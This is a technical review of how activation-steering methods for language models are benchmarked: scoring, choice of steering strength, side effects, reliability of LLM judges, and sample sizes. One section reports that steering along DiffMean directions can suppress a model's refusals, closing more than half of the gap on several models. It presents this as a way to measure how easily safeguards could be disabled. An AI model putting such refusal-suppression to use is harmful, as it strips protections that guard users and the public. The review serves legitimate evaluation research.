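A concept's average score can hide large differences between requests. For FLAS on the smaller model, scores for the same concept had a standard deviation of about 0.43 across ten requests. The averages of different concepts had a standard deviation of only 0.24, and part of that comes from having just ten requests per concept. Removing this part leaves

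√(0.24² − 0.43²/10) ≈ 0.20

so scores vary about twice as much within a concept as between concepts. Not all of the variation within a concept comes from the requests, because the model samples its words at random and the judge isn't perfectly consistent. Several answers to each request would separate these causes.

It might seem to follow that a benchmark should use many requests for each concept. But if the budget allows a fixed number of answers, it is better to add concepts. With C concepts and P requests for each, the standard error of the overall mean is roughly

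√(0.20²/C + 0.43²/(C · P))

For 1,000 answers, this gives 0.065 with 10 concepts and 100 requests each, 0.024 with 100 concepts and 10 requests each, and 0.016 with 500 concepts and two requests each. Adding a concept reduces both kinds of uncertainty because it also adds new requests. Methods that need a separate steering strength for each concept still require enough extra requests to choose it well.

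An average also can't show whether a vector sometimes has the opposite of its intended effect. Suppose one vector raises the concept rating by 0.5 on every request, while another raises it by 1 on three-quarters of them and lowers it by 1 on the rest. Both have an average effect of 0.5, but a developer would have good reason to avoid the second. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found such reversals with DiffMean vectors.

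AxBench could hardly detect such a reversal. An unsteered answer about coffee stains already gets a concept rating of 0 for lighthouses, so a vector that suppresses lighthouses gets the same rating as one that does nothing. Ratings have more room to fall at SteerEval's first two levels, where unsteered answers often already show some of the behaviour. An experimenter could compare each steered answer with the unsteered answer to the same question and report how many ratings rose, stayed the same or fell.

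## How should strength be chosen and side effects be counted?

Steering harder usually brings out more of the concept, until the answers drift off topic or stop making sense. On AxBench, Wu and colleagues found that every method's instruction rating fell steadily as the steering factor rose, which agrees with Anthropic's 2024 study of SAE features and social bias. At the earlier layer in each model, the concept rating rose and then fell, presumably because badly damaged text no longer expresses anything clearly. At the later layers it mostly kept rising, so a model could still mention the concept at strengths where it no longer answered the question.

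Each strength gives a method a different pair of concept and instruction ratings, and together the pairs form a trade-off curve. Among the methods that Wu and colleagues plotted, ReFT-r1 had the best curve, with the highest concept rating at every instruction rating.

Training can make a method less sensitive to strength. On Gemma-2-9B, Jin and colleagues found that DiffMean and ReFT-r1 collapsed at high strengths, while the concept rating for FLAS kept rising and its other two ratings stayed high. They trained FLAS at random strengths between 0.5 and 2, and on the smaller model it remained usable at strengths up to 4. They also penalised it for moving activations in similar directions for different concepts. Without this penalty, its score at strength 2 was 0.932 instead of 1.015, and they report that the penalty matters especially at strengths beyond the training range.

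### Why the test needs fresh requests

AxBench tries 14 steering factors for each concept, picks the one with the best average score on five requests, and reports that factor's average on five others. Reporting its average on the first five would overstate how well it works, because the highest of 14 noisy averages is partly due to luck.

Suppose all 14 factors are equally good and single answers have a standard deviation of 0.6. An average of five answers then has a standard deviation of 0.6/√5 ≈ 0.27. The highest of 14 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.70 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring factor's average would be about 0.46 too high, which is nearly twice DiffMean's AxBench score of 0.239.

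The bias can inflate the scores of weak methods the most. If a method scores 1.2 on one answer in ten and 0 on the rest at every strength, its true average is 0.12, but the best of 14 independent five-answer averages would be about 0.44. Prompting and LoRA have no strength to choose, so their scores would not be inflated this way. Skipping the second set of requests would therefore distort the ranking as well as the scores.

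In practice, the factors aren't independent, because experimenters test them on the same requests and a factor of 1.0 produces much the same edit as 1.2. If the 14 factors behaved like four independent ones, the bias would be about 0.28 instead of 0.46. It would be even smaller if one factor were clearly better than the others, because chance would then rarely determine which factor scored highest.

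Testing on fresh requests removes the exaggeration, but the chosen strength may still be the wrong one. If one strength truly averages 0.6 and another 0.4, the worse one will score higher about 30% of the time when each is tried on five answers. With 15 answers each, this falls to about 18%. AxBench's scores are therefore fair estimates of what a user would get after tuning on five requests, but somewhat lower than the same vectors could achieve with better tuning.

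### One strength per concept, one per method, or the whole curve

Choosing a strength for each concept suits a developer who cares about a single concept and can spend time on it. Someone who offers thousands of concepts, or lets users describe their own, would need one setting that works for all of them. These two ways of choosing strength can give very different scores, as in this invented example.

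| Strength | Concept A | Concept B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The method scores 1.2 when the strength is chosen separately for each concept, but at most 0.8 when both concepts must share one strength. A method whose vectors all work best at the same strength would lose nothing by sharing it, so the rule for choosing strength can change which method scores highest.

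Jin and colleagues used one strength for all concepts, and so did two benchmarks from 2026. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced SteerScope, which uses the strength with the best average AxBench score over all concepts. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) picked each method's strength on separate calibration questions and kept it for every later test. When several strengths did about equally well, they chose one whose neighbouring strengths also did well, which is a sensible guard against picking a strength that scored well by luck.

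An experimenter can avoid choosing a strength by plotting the concept rating against the damage, with one point for each strength and a single point for prompting. A method beats another point on the plot if, at some strength, it produces more of the concept with less damage. If two methods' curves cross, neither is better overall, and the choice between them depends on how much of the concept someone wants.

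Even a curve can mislead if each point averages over all concepts at the same strength, because the best strength can differ between concepts. In the table above, that average never exceeds 0.8, although the same vectors could reach 1.2 if strength were set separately for each concept. SteerScope draws its curves this way, so they may understate what a carefully tuned vector can do for one concept.

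### When counting a side effect reverses the ranking

The ranking also depends on what counts as damage. AxBench doesn't penalise lost knowledge. Suppose an experimenter also measures accuracy on exam questions while the steering is on, and defines

combined score = (AxBench score) / 2 − (accuracy lost)

Halving the AxBench score puts both terms on a scale from 0 to 1. The numbers below are invented.

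| Setting | AxBench score | Accuracy lost | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A at high strength | 1.20 | 0.18 | 0.420 |
| Method A at low strength | 1.05 | 0.02 | 0.505 |
| Method B | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.470 |

AxBench's rule would choose the high strength for method A, and A would then beat method B by 1.20 to 1.00. Subtracting the lost accuracy puts B ahead, 0.470 to 0.420. But this comparison is unfair to A, because the experimenter chose its strength using a score that ignored accuracy. At the low strength, A wins again. Experimenters should use the same score to choose strengths and to make the final comparison.

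The ranking also depends on how much weight lost accuracy gets. If lost accuracy counted half as much, A at high strength would score 0.510 and B 0.485, so the ranking wouldn't change. The two settings swap places once the weight exceeds two-thirds.

In SteerScope's results for Gemma-2-9B, the ranking of ReFT-r1 and prompting reverses when side effects are counted. On English requests, ReFT-r1 raised the concept rating by 1.24 points and prompting raised it by 1.08. But ReFT-r1 also lowered the relevance of the answers by 0.91 points, compared with 0.04 for prompting. On AxBench's overall score, which includes relevance and fluency, prompting gained 1.03 points and ReFT-r1 only 0.58.

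### What SteerScope measures

Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B: simple directions such as DiffMean, trained edits such as ReFT-r1, networks that turn descriptions into edits, and baselines including prompting and LoRA. The single-layer methods all edited layer 20. For each instruction in the training data, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote one response with the concept and one without. In AxBench, the two responses came from different models.

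The benchmark has 15 metrics. One is AxBench's concept rating, eleven measure side effects, one measures transfer to other languages, and two measure dependence on the training data. These are the side effects:

| Test | What steering might damage | Concepts used |
|---|---|---|
| Two AxBench ratings | Relevance to the request; fluency | 500 |
| MMLU | Knowledge, in multiple-choice exam questions | 500 |
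| TruthfulQA | Choosing a true statement over a common misconception | 500 |
| BBQ (two scores) | Freedom from social stereotypes, with and without enough context to answer | 500 |
| SuperGLUE | Language understanding | 50 |
| MATH | Solving easy mathematical problems | 50 |
| IFEval | Following instructions that a program can check | 50 |
| JailbreakBench (two scores) | Refusing harmful requests; answering harmless ones | 50 |

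For each metric, Yang and colleagues compare the steered model with the unsteered one on the same examples:

degradation = (unsteered score − steered score) / (range of the scale)

The sign of a degradation is reversed where a lower score is better, as with stereotypes. The composite side effect is the plain average of the eleven degradations. Suppose fluency falls from 1.9 to 1.5 on its scale of 0 to 2, MMLU accuracy falls from 60% to 55%, and the success rate of harmful requests rises from 2% to 12%. The degradations are 0.20, 0.05 and 0.10. If the other eight scores don't change, the composite is 0.35/11 ≈ 0.03, so a small composite can hide a serious problem on one test.

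SteerScope includes the label-shuffled DiffMean control that AxBench lacks. On English requests, the control changed the overall score by −0.006 on the smaller model and by 0.027 on the larger one. PCA raised the score by 0.082 and 0.096, respectively, and single SAE features raised it by 0.074 and 0.079. Both methods therefore seem to do better than chance, but not by much.

### Activation steering against prompting

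On either model, no activation method got more of the concept into the answers than prompting did without also causing more composite side effects. The all-layer version of PSR, which learns to imitate a prompt's effect on activations, raised the concept rating by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one. Its composite side effects were 0.11 and 0.12, which means the eleven metrics fell by an average of 11% and 12% of their ranges.

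PSR beats prompting on AxBench's own score, and SteerScope's results for English requests suggest why it does less well on the wider test. On Gemma-2-9B, PSR lowered relevance by 0.20 points and fluency by 0.10, or 0.10 and 0.05 after dividing by the range. A composite degradation of 0.12 over eleven metrics means a total of about 1.32, so relevance and fluency account for only about a ninth of it. On the smaller model, they account for just under a quarter. These shares are rough because the English test used fewer concepts than the main one, but most of the degradation seems to come from tests that AxBench doesn't run.

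Despite this finding, PSR may still be better than prompting for some purposes. The model expressed the concept more strongly with PSR than with the prompt, and a developer who needs this might accept the side effects. Yang and colleagues consider steering useful because an experimenter can turn it up that high.

Among the activation methods, those trained on the model's output generally had better curves than those computed directly from activations, much as on AxBench. Composite damage generally rose with the concept rating, except sometimes under weak steering, which improved some of the unrelated scores. On MMLU, reversing the steering vectors removed these gains or turned them into losses, so the gains weren't just an effect of disturbing the model slightly. A vector for one concept may also contain something that helps with exam questions.

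Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer and colleagues, 2026), as finding a similar trade-off between capability and behaviour when steering with features.

### How much depends on SteerScope's choices?

Equal weights are easy to challenge, since few developers care equally about easy mathematics and harmful requests. Yang and colleagues therefore drew a million random sets of weights and checked for each whether any steering method beat prompting on both the concept and the composite. When all sets of weights were equally likely, no method did so in 99.83% of draws on the smaller model and 99.92% on the larger one. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, the figures dropped to 88.61% and 92.07%. This result doesn't depend on weighting the metrics exactly equally, but a developer who cares about only one or two metrics should look at those directly.

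Random weights don't fix problems with how each metric enters the average. TruthfulQA offers two answers, so guessing scores 50%. If steering reduces a model from 60% to pure guessing, the model has lost all the ability the test can detect, yet the measured degradation is only 0.10. Improvements also cancel damage. If a model complies with 10% more harmful requests and wrongly refuses 10% fewer harmless ones, the two changes add up to zero, although the first could be dangerous. This is also a practical concern, because Yang and colleagues found that rankings by false refusals often had weak or negative correlations with rankings by other metrics.

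They also chose each method's strength using the same English requests they used for evaluation, and they acknowledge that this may inflate the scores. The effect should be small, because the average covers 5,000 answers (500 concepts with ten requests each). Under the same assumptions as before, the best of 14 factors would score only about 0.014 too high, compared with 0.46 for a choice based on five answers. The trade-off curves include all the strengths, so they don't depend on this choice.

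Fifty concepts are enough to estimate a rough average for the expensive metrics. Each concept comes with at least 20 examples, so every metric uses at least 1,000 examples at each strength. But 50 concepts are too few to find rare failures reliably. If one concept in a hundred made the model comply with harmful requests, a random sample of 50 would include none of those concepts about 61% of the time. A sample of 500 would miss them all less than 1% of the time.

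FLAS may not have had a full test either. Yang and colleagues trained it on 500 concepts, whereas Jin and colleagues used about 16,000. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, FLAS began to outperform prompting on held-out concepts only when the number of training concepts reached somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500. SteerScope's task is easier because it tests concepts that FLAS has seen, but the result is still little evidence of how a fully trained version would perform.

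The choice of layer also complicates comparisons between the two models. Layer 20 is about 77% of the way through the smaller model but 48% of the way through the larger one. AxBench's scores were much lower for edits late in a model, so if the larger model scores better, part of the improvement may come from the position of the edit.

Finally, the benchmark leaves steering on during every test. This suits a product that must always show a certain trait, but a developer who only wants lighthouses in creative writing could switch the vector off for mathematics, which would avoid some of the damage that the composite counts.

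### Side effects on safety

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) focused on behaviours that matter for safety. It applied five methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to suppress refusals, reduce hallucinations and reduce social bias. Suppressing refusals tests how easily someone could disable a model's safeguards. The study then checked for changes across 18 datasets, which also cover flattery, reasoning, moral judgement and political views.

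Their score for the intended change is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved:

effectiveness = average of (steered − unsteered) / (1 − unsteered)

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 and raising one from 0.9 to 0.95 both give 0.5. For unintended changes, they use

entanglement = √(average of (steered − unsteered)²)

over the datasets that steering wasn't meant to affect. If one score rises by 0.1, another falls by 0.1 and two stay the same, entanglement is √(0.02/4) ≈ 0.07, whereas SteerScope's composite would be zero. Squaring prevents gains from hiding losses, but it also counts a welcome improvement as a side effect. For political views this is reasonable, because a developer who wants fewer hallucinations presumably doesn't want a shift in either direction.

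Removing a DiffMean direction from the activations, or shifting the activations along it towards their average on texts without the behaviour, closed more than half of the gap for refusal suppression on every model except Gemma-2-2B. Steering against bias never closed more than 20% of the gap. Results for hallucination varied widely. When the task was to avoid unsupported claims, two methods improved the accuracy of factual answers by roughly 50% in Llama, but no method had much effect on this task in Gemma or Qwen.

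Entanglement was worst for social behaviours, such as not flattering the user, and for moral and political judgement. It exceeded 10% in Llama and was about 5% in the other two models. In the worst individual cases, social behaviours deteriorated by up to 76%, and suppressing refusals worsened moral judgement by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers by up to 28% to the left or 25% to the right, depending on the model. These are extremes from many combinations, so experimenters should check for such effects but not assume they are typical.

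Reasoning changed by less than 2% on average, which seems to conflict with the idea that steering damages general ability. But Siu and colleagues limited the strength in advance. They chose the layer and strength with the best validation score, after discarding any setting that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary instructions. They measured the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities p before steering and q after it:

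KL = Σ p log(p / q)

If the unsteered model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the steered model gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence is about 0.12. The limit was an average of 0.1. Removing this limit made steering against refusals and hallucinations more effective but often more than doubled entanglement.

They also tried steering only when a prompt's activations resembled those of the prompts that needed it. For refusal suppression, this was as effective as steering without a limit, and entanglement stayed close to its level with the limit. It worked badly for bias because the test questions were too similar to the ordinary instructions used for calibration, so steering switched on when it shouldn't have. After conditional steering against hallucination, Llama still complied with more harmful requests, showed much more explicit bias and did worse on moral questions.

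Siu and colleagues summarise the trade-off by dividing effectiveness by entanglement, but this ratio can favour methods that have little effect. Linear artificial tomography scored 7.05 for bias in Gemma and 8.37 in Qwen, although every bias result was below 20% effectiveness. Removing the DiffMean direction in Llama scored lower, at 6.70 for refusal, even though it closed over half of the gap. Reporting effectiveness and entanglement separately is more informative than reporting their ratio.

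### When the language, data or prompt changes

A strength that works in one setting may do more damage in another. Yang and colleagues tested this by keeping each method's strength fixed and giving the requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They define retention as the average gain in overall score across these languages divided by the gain in English. All gains are relative to the unsteered model in the same language. The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B.

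| Method | Concept gain, English | Overall gain, English | Overall gain, other languages | Retention | Overall gain with 24 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSR, all layers | 1.41 | 1.18 | 1.13 | 96% | 0.91 |
| Prompting | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 95% | 1.06 |
| LoReFT | 1.23 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 80% | 0.59 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 76% | 0.71 |
| RePS | 1.39 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 76% | 0.58 |
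| FLAS | 1.15 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 70% | 0.17 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 94% | 0.09 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.24 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 61% | 0.23 |
| DiffMean | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 88% | 0.21 |
| Linear probe | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 123% | 0.14 |

The linear probe had the highest retention but one of the lowest scores in every language, so retention means little without the size of the gain. Differences in retention were larger on Gemma-2-2B, where prompting retained 100% of its gain, PSR 92%, DiffMean 46% and FLAS 43%.

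Most methods scored worse outside English because the answers became less relevant and fluent, not because the concept disappeared. HyperSteer raised the concept rating on the smaller model by 0.79 in English and 0.80 in the other languages. But the loss of relevance rose from 0.34 in English to 0.72 in the other languages, and the loss of fluency rose from 0.16 to 0.45. Of the 13 methods with a sizeable effect on that model, 11 reduced relevance more outside English. An experimenter who measured only the concept would have concluded that steering transferred almost perfectly.

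The last column comes from a separate test of how much data each method needs. Yang and colleagues trained the methods on 24 examples per concept instead of 144 and repeated this with five different samples. This test isn't limited to concepts about ordinary text, so small differences from the English column don't mean much, but large ones, such as those for LoRA and FLAS, probably do. In a related test with as few as six examples, HyperSteer and DiffMean kept a relatively large share of their full effect, while PSR, FLAS, LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed more data. Even so, PSR had the highest gain of any trained method at 24 examples, so a method that depends heavily on data can still be the best choice when data is scarce.

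FaithSteer-BENCH, by Ding and colleagues, uses multiple-choice questions on eight behaviours, including hallucination, refusal and power-seeking. A method has to pass three gates at its fixed strength: it must control the behaviour, preserve general ability, and keep working under stress. The stress tests change the prompt by giving the model a role to play, rewriting the template, translating or encoding the question, or including fewer examples. Because a method must pass every gate, strong control can't make up for serious damage to general ability, as it could if the scores were averaged.

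Some methods failed even before any stress was applied. On hallucination questions, adding a DiffMean vector raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 58% to 84%, but left Llama-2-13B-Chat at 58%. PCA lowered the 7B model's accuracy to 28%, even though Ding and colleagues had chosen its strength for good control on the calibration questions. Every accuracy they report for this behaviour and for refusal is a multiple of 2%, which suggests that each test had only 50 questions. If so, the standard error is as high as seven percentage points, and the smaller gains could easily be due to chance.

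The calibration rule may also make some methods look more harmful than they need to be. Ding and colleagues chose the strength that gave the most control, without considering general ability. A method might fail the second gate at this strength but pass both gates at a lower one, like method A in the earlier example.

In stress tests scored from 0 to 1, the DiffMean vector's control over hallucination on Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 0.78 to 0.67 when the prompt gave the model a role, and to 0.72 with a different template. On Gemma-7B it fell from 0.80 to 0.75 with a role and to 0.78 with the different template, and on Qwen-2.5-7B it rose slightly in both tests. These changes don't isolate the effect of steering, because a role can change the unsteered model's answers too. The unsteered Llama scored 0.59 without a role. If a role lowered this to 0.48, the vector would still add 0.19, the same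 as without a role.

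## How far can the scores be trusted?

Ding and colleagues' hallucination test has only 50 questions, so chance alone can move a method's accuracy by several percentage points. AxBench has many more answers per method, but it uses an LLM judge to rate them, which adds another source of error. The preprint by Wu and colleagues doesn't compare the judge's ratings with human ones, so evidence about LLM judges has to come from other studies.

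### Errors that average out and errors that don't

A judge can be unreliable on single answers and still rank methods well. Suppose its errors on the overall score are random, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average of a concept's five answers then has an error of about 0.22, which is too large for us to tell whether a vector works for that concept. The average of all 2,500 answers in one AxBench setting has an error of only 0.01.

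Collecting more answers doesn't reduce errors that all go in the same direction. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered towards "cavalry", the judge gave a zero to text about a hungry horse. If that feature always produces text about horses, the judge will give every answer a zero, and more answers won't show whether it was too strict.

AxBench's formula magnifies a judge's tendency to detect concepts that aren't there. Suppose the judge detects a trace of the concept in 5% of fluent, relevant answers that don't contain it. Each of these answers gets ratings of 1, 2 and 2, for an overall score of 1.5. A method that did nothing would then average 0.075, while AxBench's linear probe averaged 0.098. Missing the concept in 5% of successful answers would lower prompting's score of 0.894 by only about 0.045. Judge errors therefore matter most for the lowest-scoring methods. Scoring the unsteered model's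 answers for the same concepts would show how large these errors are.

### Do different judges reach the same conclusions?

The most detailed check comes from Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*. They steered Llama-3.2-3B on questions about climate towards one of four values: scientific accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, or duties to future generations. They found that rating each answer separately couldn't detect such subtle shifts in emphasis. Instead, the judge saw a steered and an unsteered answer in random order and chose the one that put more emphasis on a named value, or called a tie. The score is

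net steering effect = (win rate on the target value) − (average win rate on the other three)

with a tie counted as half a win. A vector that made the model more opinionated about everything would score zero.

Their main finding concerns overlapping vectors, such as those for social justice and future generations, which have a cosine similarity of 0.87. To correct for the overlap, the researchers combined all four vectors so that the result had a dot product of zero with every vector except the target. They then had DeepSeek and GPT-4o judge the same answers to 50 questions. The table shows net steering effects in percentage points.

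| Method | DeepSeek | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| DiffMean, corrected | 15.3 | 15.4 |
| PCA, corrected | 6.8 | 7.9 |
| PCA | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| DiffMean | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| DiffMean from one pair of prompts, corrected | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| Linear probe, corrected | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Each value at a different layer | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Linear probe | 1.5 | 8.1 |
| DiffMean from one pair of prompts | −1.7 | 3.7 |

On single comparisons, the two judges gave the same verdict 59.2% of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts this for the agreement that chance would produce:

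κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two judges agreed on 59.2% of 7,200 comparisons. With three possible verdicts, they would agree about 33% of the time by chance, so κ = (0.592 − 0.328) / (1 − 0.328) ≈ 0.393, which is only moderate agreement. Even when neither judge called a tie, they chose different answers 27% of the time.

A second judge confirms the winner, which leads by a wide margin under both judges, but gives little support to the ranking of the other methods. Pan and colleagues write that the judges agree closely at the level of methods, yet the uncorrected probe comes eighth under DeepSeek and second under GPT-4o. Among the eight methods below the winner, the judges agree on the order of 17 of the 28 pairs, compared with the 14 expected by chance. Both judges assessed the same answers, so different questions or generations can't explain the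 disagreement.

The correction also helped DiffMean with other judges. The gain was 7.4 points with GPT-5-mini on 100 questions. On the full set of 200, it was 8.1 points with DeepSeek and 9.5 with a local copy of Llama-3.1-8B (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 13.9). The Llama judge agreed with DeepSeek on only 55.6% of single comparisons, so its individual verdicts were no more dependable.

Rewording the judge's question affected the results about as much as using a different judge. In a separate test, DeepSeek compared corrected and uncorrected answers directly on 50 items. It preferred the corrected answer on 40% of them when asked which placed more emphasis on the value, 48% when asked which expressed it more strongly, and 66% when asked which prioritised it. A reworded rubric can therefore reverse a close result. The researchers had picked these items to be evenly balanced, so the figures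 don't show whether the corrected or uncorrected answers are better.

### What happened when people checked the judge

Pan and colleagues also asked five people to make 240 of the same comparisons. The majority human verdict matched the judge's 70% of the time (κ = 0.51). The three people who labelled every item agreed with one another less (κ = 0.41).

This doesn't mean that the judge is more reliable than a person, because a majority verdict contains less noise than one person's verdict and so should be easier to agree with. The researchers also excluded one of the five people, whose labels hardly correlated with the others' or the judge's. Removing someone partly for disagreeing with the judge can only make the judge look better. A fairer test would take each person in turn and compare both that person's labels and the judge's with the majority verdict of the others.

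The human verdicts support the correction, but they differ from the judge's on what it improved. In the judge's verdicts, the correction mainly reduced the win rate on other values, from 49.4% to 42.9%, and barely changed the target win rate, which went from 55.2% to 56.8%. People chose the steered answer more often on the target value when the correction was used. The published rates correspond to 7 of 47 items without the correction and 16 of 49 with it, a gap of about two standard errors. On other values, they chose the steered answer on 9 of 78 items without the correction and 9 of 66 with it, so there was no visible reduction. Part of the disagreement between people and the judge may come from ties, which count as half a win in the judge's rates but as no win in the human rates. It would help to know how often people preferred the unsteered answer.

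### One model in several roles

In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote the training responses that contain each concept, wrote the instructions for the prompt baseline, and judged the results. It was also one of the two models that wrote most of the concept labels. Other judges would probably share some of its tendencies, but using the same model in all these roles creates a more specific problem.

The label "Statements about the nature and condition of entities" is vague, so GPT-4o-mini has to interpret it both when writing examples and when rating answers. If it interprets the label the same way each time, methods trained on its examples get credit for matching that interpretation, while an SAE feature that fits the label in another way does not. This would favour prompting and the supervised methods over the SAE.

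A shared bias can't fully explain the SAE's low score. DiffMean and the linear probe also learned from GPT-4o-mini's examples, and the probe scored below the SAE. When Arad and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge and combined ratings more generously, the unfiltered SAE features still scored far below the published result for prompting. A shared bias could more easily determine the order of methods with similar scores.

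An experimenter can measure this bias by training two versions of a method, each on examples written by a model from a different family, and scoring both versions with a judge from each family. These scores are invented.

| Training examples from | Judge from family A | Judge from family B |
|---|---|---|
| Family A | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Family B | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Family A's examples lead by 0.10 under its own judge and trail by 0.06 under the other. The average advantage from matching the writer to the judge is half the difference between these gaps, (0.10 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.08. A stricter judge or a better writer doesn't change this number, because those effects cancel out in the comparison.

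A test that depends less on the original judge can also help. In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) trained low-rank changes to a model's attention layers on AxBench's collection of example responses. Their method beat prompting on AxBench for all six models they tested, but that may partly reflect a judge that favours text like the training examples. They then used the same trained changes on *CLaS-Bench*, where a classifier checks the language of the answer, so a preference for such text can't explain the gains on that measure. The share of answers in the right language was higher than with the benchmark's reference method on all six models, rising from 83.3% to 94.2% on Gemma-2-2B.

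### Scales and formulas

The rating scale can change how well a judge matches people. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares human and LLM ratings on three scales and six benchmarks, and reports the best overall agreement on a scale from 0 to 5. AxBench uses a scale from 0 to 2, so the judge has to give the same rating to answers of rather different quality. However, adding more levels wouldn't remove the harmonic mean's sharp drop at zero.

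A finer scale doesn't help if nearly every answer gets the top mark. On PersonalityBench, a test of personality traits that Jafari and colleagues also used, average fluency was 4.99 or 5.00 for every model and method. Fluency made up half of the overall score, so that half barely distinguished the methods, which differed by at most 0.05. On AxBench, prompted answers from the same six models averaged only 1.06 to 1.41 out of 2 for fluency. The tasks differ, but a fluency rating clearly has a fixed meaning only within its own rubric.

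Scores with the same name can also come from different formulas. For prompting on Gemma-2-2B, Jafari and colleagues report average ratings of 0.74, 1.77 and 1.06 and an overall AxBench score of 1.05, the harmonic mean of those averages. This formula, like the one Arad and colleagues used, can give a higher score than AxBench's own. MetaSteer's 1.51 can therefore be compared with the 1.05 beside it, but not with scores on AxBench's leaderboard.

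### Measuring steering without a judge

A program can check for some concepts. It can look for a telephone number, count sections or test whether a text is valid JSON, and it will give the same result every time. But the rule may be narrower than the concept. A search for "hooray" can't distinguish a good answer containing the word from one that repeats it 50 times, and it misses an enthusiastic answer that uses other words. Rules also need to be checked against human judgments. In the study by Khan and colleagues, a keyword classifier found only 57.5% of refusals.

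Language identification works on a much wider range of text, since almost any fluent paragraph in German is recognisable as German. It works less well on very short answers, code, or text that mixes languages. It also doesn't measure whether the answer is good, so *CLaS-Bench* still needs an LLM judge for relevance.

Another option is to skip generation and measure the probability the steered model assigns to a fixed text. Much as in RePS training, an experimenter can compare the average log-probability per token of a response that expresses the concept with that of an ordinary response, with and without steering. This involves no judge and no random sampling, so it can detect small effects. But those effects may be too small to change the generated text. If steering raises a word's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, its log-probability rises by 6.9, but the word still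 almost never appears. The measure also rewards one particular way of expressing the concept. And it would favor methods such as SSV and RePS, whose training raises the likelihood of such responses, even if the text they generated were poor.

Human raters come closest to what most benchmarks are trying to measure, but they disagree with each other and cost far more. Pan and colleagues paid less than $20 in total for more than 180,000 automatic judgments. A sensible compromise is to have people rate a random sample of each method's answers and use it to correct the judge:

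corrected score = judge's average on all answers + average of (human − judge) on the sample

If the difference between human and judge scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 across answers, a correction estimated from 200 answers has a standard error of 0.5/√200 ≈ 0.035. That is small enough to detect a bias of 0.1 but not one of 0.02. Each method needs its own sample, because the judge may score some kinds of text too high and others too low.

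### Why the concept is the unit of sampling

Even with a perfect judge, a score depends on which concepts the experimenters happened to include. Answers for the same concept tend to succeed or fail together, because they all use the same vector. Counting them as independent makes a result look more certain than it is.

With ten answers for each of 500 concepts, the published standard error for FLAS on the smaller Gemma model is 0.010. FLAS's scores have standard deviations of about 0.20 between concepts and 0.43 within them, so treating all 5,000 answers as independent would understate the standard error, giving √(0.20² + 0.43²)/√5,000 ≈ 0.007. The understatement is much worse with few concepts. For ten concepts with 100 answers each, the correct standard error is 0.065, and the naive calculation gives 0.015.

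Whether the correction by Pan and colleagues has a statistically significant effect can depend on whether we count questions or values as the observations. They repeated their experiment on medical ethics, again with four values. The correction raised the net steering effect by 35.3 points for evidence, 13.2 for autonomy and 3.0 for fair distribution, and lowered it by 4.6 for duties of care. The average gain is 11.7 points, and their test across 50 questions gives p = 0.004. But if we treat the four values as a sample of all the values someone might want to steer, there are only four observations, with a standard deviation of 17.3. The standard error is then 17.3/√4 ≈ 8.7, and a t-test gives p ≈ 0.27. Both calculations are correct. The gain would probably recur on new questions about these four values, but the correction might not help with a fifth value.

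Other benchmarks contain similar repetition. In CLaS-Bench, an unusual question affects 32 answers per target language, one for each translation. In AxBench, an experimenter should treat a group of near-duplicate labels, such as those about error messages, as a single unit.

### How many concepts separate two methods?

Wu and colleagues publish their leaderboard without error bars, so readers have to estimate which gaps are meaningful. Across 500 concepts, FLAS's scores had a standard deviation of 0.221, so the standard error of its mean score is 0.221/√500 ≈ 0.010. If two methods both had this spread and their errors were independent, a gap of 0.05 between their mean scores would be about 3.6 times the standard error of the difference, which is more than chance would usually produce.

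If each method has its own random list of C concepts, the standard error of the difference is 0.221 · √(2/C). A measured gap of 0.05 is significant at the usual 5% level when it is 1.96 standard errors from zero, which takes about 150 concepts per method. But if the true gap is 0.05, half of experiments that size will measure a smaller gap and fail to detect it. To detect it 80% of the time, the true gap has to equal 2.80 standard errors, which takes about 306 concepts per method.

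Testing both methods on the same concepts is more efficient. Here are invented scores for four concepts.

| | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 | Concept 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Method B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Difference | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The two methods' scores differ by 0.1 on average, with a standard error of 0.35 if the scores are treated as two separate lists. A paired analysis, which uses the difference between the methods on each of the four concepts, has a standard error of 0.04. These differences vary much less than the scores do because pairing removes the variation that comes from some concepts being harder for both methods.

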